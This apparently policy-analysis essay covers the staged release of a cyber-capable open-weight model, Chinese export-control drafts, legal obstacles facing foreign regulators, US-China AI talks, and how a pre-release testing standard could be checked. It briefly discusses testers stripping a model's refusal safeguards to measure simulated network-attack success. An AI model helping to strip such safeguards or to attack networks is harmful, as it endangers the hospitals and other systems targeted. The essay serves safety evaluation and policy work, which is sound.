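Huang's test would probably have covered GLM-5.3, which is very good at finding vulnerabilities. It might also cover most good coding models, since finding flaws is part of writing good software. Lawmakers would need to specify a level of ability as well as the subject.

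### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

As far as outsiders know, Z.ai itself decided to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it gave only selected security partners access, in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia had written a risk framework with Z.ai, so it had some stake in the company's good behaviour.

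Z.ai published the weights two weeks later, on 28 August. It said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights.

GLM-5.3's licence also offers some protection. According to a report on the Chinese news site ifeng, it requires an organisation with annual turnover above $10 billion to undergo a security review before offering the model to others as a service. That would cover Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not a small host or a criminal with a private server. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence, which has no such condition.

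The *GLM-5.3* model page on Hugging Face shows 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, which need less memory than the original. The page also says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from later training. A regulator who had tested GLM-5.2 and approved GLM-5.3 as a minor update without testing it would have missed the increase in hacking ability.

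The two-week gap wasn't unusual, either. Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after opening its service. A developer has commercial reasons to wait, because it is the only company selling the model until it publishes the weights, and a warning that a model is dangerously capable is also good advertising. Z.ai doesn't seem to have said what test result would have made it cancel the release. But it did give trusted defenders a head start and set a precedent that other Chinese labs will find awkward to ignore.

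OpenAI and Anthropic place more lasting restrictions on their best hacking models by requiring organisations to register to use them. Z.ai gave up that option when it published the weights, and Axios reports that the company admitted it couldn't control what people did with the model afterwards.

### Reports and drafts of export limits

In July 2026 it looked as if Beijing might end such releases. The Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Reuters' three anonymous sources said that the limits might apply only to future models and that officials had also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences.

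Uren suspected that month that the "golden age" of capable open-weight models was ending, but the draft that followed was much milder than that suggested. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control list. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), 14 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted, meaning that exporters would need a licence.

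The ministry's spokesperson set out how the rules would apply to AI models in an interview with the state news agency Xinhua, published by 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. For a model on the restricted list, the treatment depends on how the developer supplies it:

| How the developer supplies a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence, granted almost as soon as the developer reports the export |
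| Has already published the weights | Not covered |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's systems | Ordinary licence |
| Sells access through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not covered |

Z.ai would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one bank in Frankfurt, but could release the same weights worldwide almost automatically. This would be an odd way to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, but it makes more sense as industrial policy, since the ministry says it wants to support an open-source ecosystem.

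The prohibited list might matter more. It includes technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, while AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities is only restricted. GLM-5.3 can do both, as well as ordinary programming. The spokesperson didn't say whether the ban covers general models like this or only purpose-built malware tools. If officials decided that it covered general models, Z.ai couldn't lawfully publish GLM-5.3's successor; otherwise, the ban would hardly affect the company.

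The list of export restrictions was a draft for public comment, although Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, describes the restrictions as in force. The ministries did introduce one temporary measure alongside the list, which requires exporters to register the listed technologies before sending them abroad. Registration would at least let Beijing see what was leaving the country, but it doesn't test whether the technologies are safe.

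### Why Beijing might keep releases open or close them

The ministry gave safety as its first reason for the AI controls. It said malicious-code technology could be used against Chinese infrastructure and that "non-state actors" might obtain it. This motive is believable because a criminal with GLM-5.3 can attack a hospital in Chengdu as easily as one in Chicago.

But the draft also covers chip design, computing clusters and solar manufacturing. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts on the need to prevent an outflow of core technologies. Some of the controls apply to top-ranked foundation models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). A model's rank is a better indicator of its commercial value than of its danger, so a control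 based on rank would cover an excellent translation model but miss a mid-ranked model that is unusually good at hacking.

Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials also worried that Washington could use Anthropic's Mythos against China. That worry could push Beijing to keep its best models at home, or to make sure that Chinese defenders everywhere have them.

The arguments for openness are mostly commercial and strategic. Li Zixuan, Z.ai's head of product, said in 2025 that an American customer wouldn't accept a Chinese company's paid service unless the company was also open. Cheung and Wang write that DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Open release lets outside developers improve the models and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to them. It also lets Chinese banks and the military run models offline, where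 no foreign supplier can cut them off.

A Z.ai engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, because few people can afford to run the largest models at scale and the Americans already have better ones. That may be true of threats from other states, but it is a weak argument about criminals, who can rent a server for a few hours.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end open releases, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could end them. If he is right, a major attack on China using a Chinese open model would do more to change the policy than any Western complaint. Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July that the world must "encourage open source and openness", but he also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. The Strategist's *Some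 Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that "open source" in Chinese official language can mean chip designs as well as model weights. Xi could therefore continue to support open source while restricting the release of model weights.

### Chinese barriers to foreign regulators

As long as Beijing allows the releases, a Western regulator has to deal with the developer directly, and Chinese law makes this harder. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $740,000) and lose its business licence.

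Suppose the EU's AI Office asks Z.ai how much compute it used to train GLM-5.3. The records are presumably in Beijing, and the AI Office can impose fines, so Article 36 probably applies. The EU's maximum fine for Z.ai is about 20 times China's, but the Chinese authorities can actually collect theirs and shut the company down. Z.ai would therefore be foolish to answer without permission.

Article 36 doesn't stop a regulator from testing published weights, since those are already outside China. It also doesn't seem to have stopped DeepSeek from dealing with consumer officials in Italy and privacy officials in South Korea. Either DeepSeek got approval or nobody in Beijing objected. The article gives Chinese officials a veto they can use at their discretion.

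On 19 August 2026 China's Justice Ministry ruled against the EU's cross-border inquiries into the retailer JD.com under EU rules on foreign subsidies, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a bulletin from a Shenzhen government trade centre. The ministry found that the EU's methods amounted to improper extraterritorial jurisdiction under Chinese regulations against such measures. Information requests under the AI Act could easily draw the same response.

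European courts haven't been very sympathetic to companies in this position. In 2024 Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, argued that Chinese law prevented it from handing over emails stored in China. The president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the Commission's demand, and an appeal failed in March 2025. But Nuctech, unlike DeepSeek, had offices in Poland and the Netherlands that the Commission could inspect and fine.

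A developer might also get into trouble at home for cooperating too closely with Europe. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on Chinese AI companies' absence from an EU code of practice, suggests that a company that signed the code and promoted its open weights in Europe might hasten Chinese export limits. That is speculation, and the October draft makes it less likely, but the worry may help explain why Chinese developers have stayed out of the code.

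A Western regulator has almost no chance of collecting a fine through a Chinese court. Chinese courts can recognise a foreign court's judgment under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, unless it harms China's sovereignty, security or public interest. A fine from the European Commission is an administrative penalty, not a civil judgment. Even if an EU court upheld the fine, it would still be a penalty owed to a foreign government, and courts in most countries refuse to collect those.

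Private claims at least have a legal route. In 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment over a failed share sale, and Chinese courts have enforced several other American judgments since. If a hospital won damages against Z.ai after a cyberattack, it could ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. But it would have to persuade the court that holding a leading AI company liable abroad didn't harm the public interest, so its chances would be poor.

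### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The remaining option is to ask the Chinese government to act. The US and Chinese presidents discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026, but very little of what they agreed is in writing.

| Subject | Where it comes from | What it says about open weights |
|---|---|---|
| A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, September 2026 | An American announcement | Nothing specific |
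| "Joint guardrails" for AI, November 2026 | Donald Trump's remarks after talks in Shenzhen | No details |
| AI "always under human control", November 2026 | China's account of the same talks | Nothing specific |
| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI, November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks | Nothing |

The September entry comes from Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the two accounts of the Shenzhen talks come from Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the military agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons,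 both governments included the agreement in their published summaries.

The incident channel could be useful in some cases. For example, if the hacker who attacked South Korean banks was using DeepSeek's own service, a message to Beijing might have led DeepSeek to close the account. Either government can also use the channel to warn the other country's defenders about an attack that nobody can stop at its source.

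The prospects for anything more ambitious are mixed. Li (2026) wrote in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* in July that the coming dialogue reflected a changing rivalry more than an easing of tensions, since both governments were tightening their control of advanced AI. China also has its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founding members in July. Under the October export draft, members would get easier access to Chinese technology. But the Commerce Ministry also said it wanted to work with other countries on the spread of dangerous AI technology and on loss of control, the problems a release standard would be meant to address.

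### How a release standard could be checked

The closest thing to joint testing so far is CAISI and AISI's assessment of Kimi K3, but that was an agreement between two Western allies, and it gave neither any say over the release.

A shared standard could require the worst-case tests and red lines that are now voluntary in Z.ai's framework with Concordia. The two governments would have to agree on where to draw the lines, and each would want to know that the other's companies were respecting them.

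Open-weight models are easier to check than closed ones because anyone can repeat the tests after release. Testers can publish the approved file's **hash**, a short code calculated from its contents, so that anyone can confirm the released file is the same. If the developer changes even one parameter, the hash no longer matches. The hash doesn't prove that the tests were any good, and each compressed or modified version of the model would have a different one.

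Testers would also need enough attempts. Suppose the standard allows a stripped model to complete a simulated network attack no more than 5 per cent of the time. If the model's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 5 per cent, 59 attempts would all fail less than 5 per cent of the time. Ten attempts, the number that Kimi K3 got, would all fail about 60 per cent of the time. At the $46 per attempt that AISI reported for GLM-5.2, 59 attempts would cost about $2,700 in computing. The harder part is finding people who can strip the model's safeguards and prompt it as well as a serious attacker would.

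Testing before release requires more trust because the developer has to give foreign testers access to unpublished weights. A company that plans to publish in two weeks has less to lose from this than Anthropic or OpenAI would. But if the model failed, the developer would have to keep the weights secret after the testers had already had access to them. The developer could keep the weights on its own machines, perhaps in a third country such as Singapore, and let the testers work there under supervision. Sending the weights abroad might require a Chinese export licence.

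Neither government would want to hand over its best hacking or pathogen tests, because the tests would reveal what its experts know. Each could run its own tests and report only whether a model passed, but a Chinese company would have good reason to distrust a failing result from an arm of the US Commerce Department. Shared tests run by a third country's institute would be easier to accept.

If a company released a model that should have failed the tests, anyone could discover this, but nobody could recall the model. The standard would therefore have to apply before release. Beijing is drafting rules that could do this by making the automatic export licence for open weights depend on the test results. The licence, otherwise a formality, would then become a safety requirement enforced by the only government these developers can't ignore.

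Beijing would presumably want the same from Washington. No American law requires OpenAI or Nvidia to test an open-weight model before publishing it. Until that changes, a Chinese official could fairly describe a release standard as a rule that applies only to Chinese companies.
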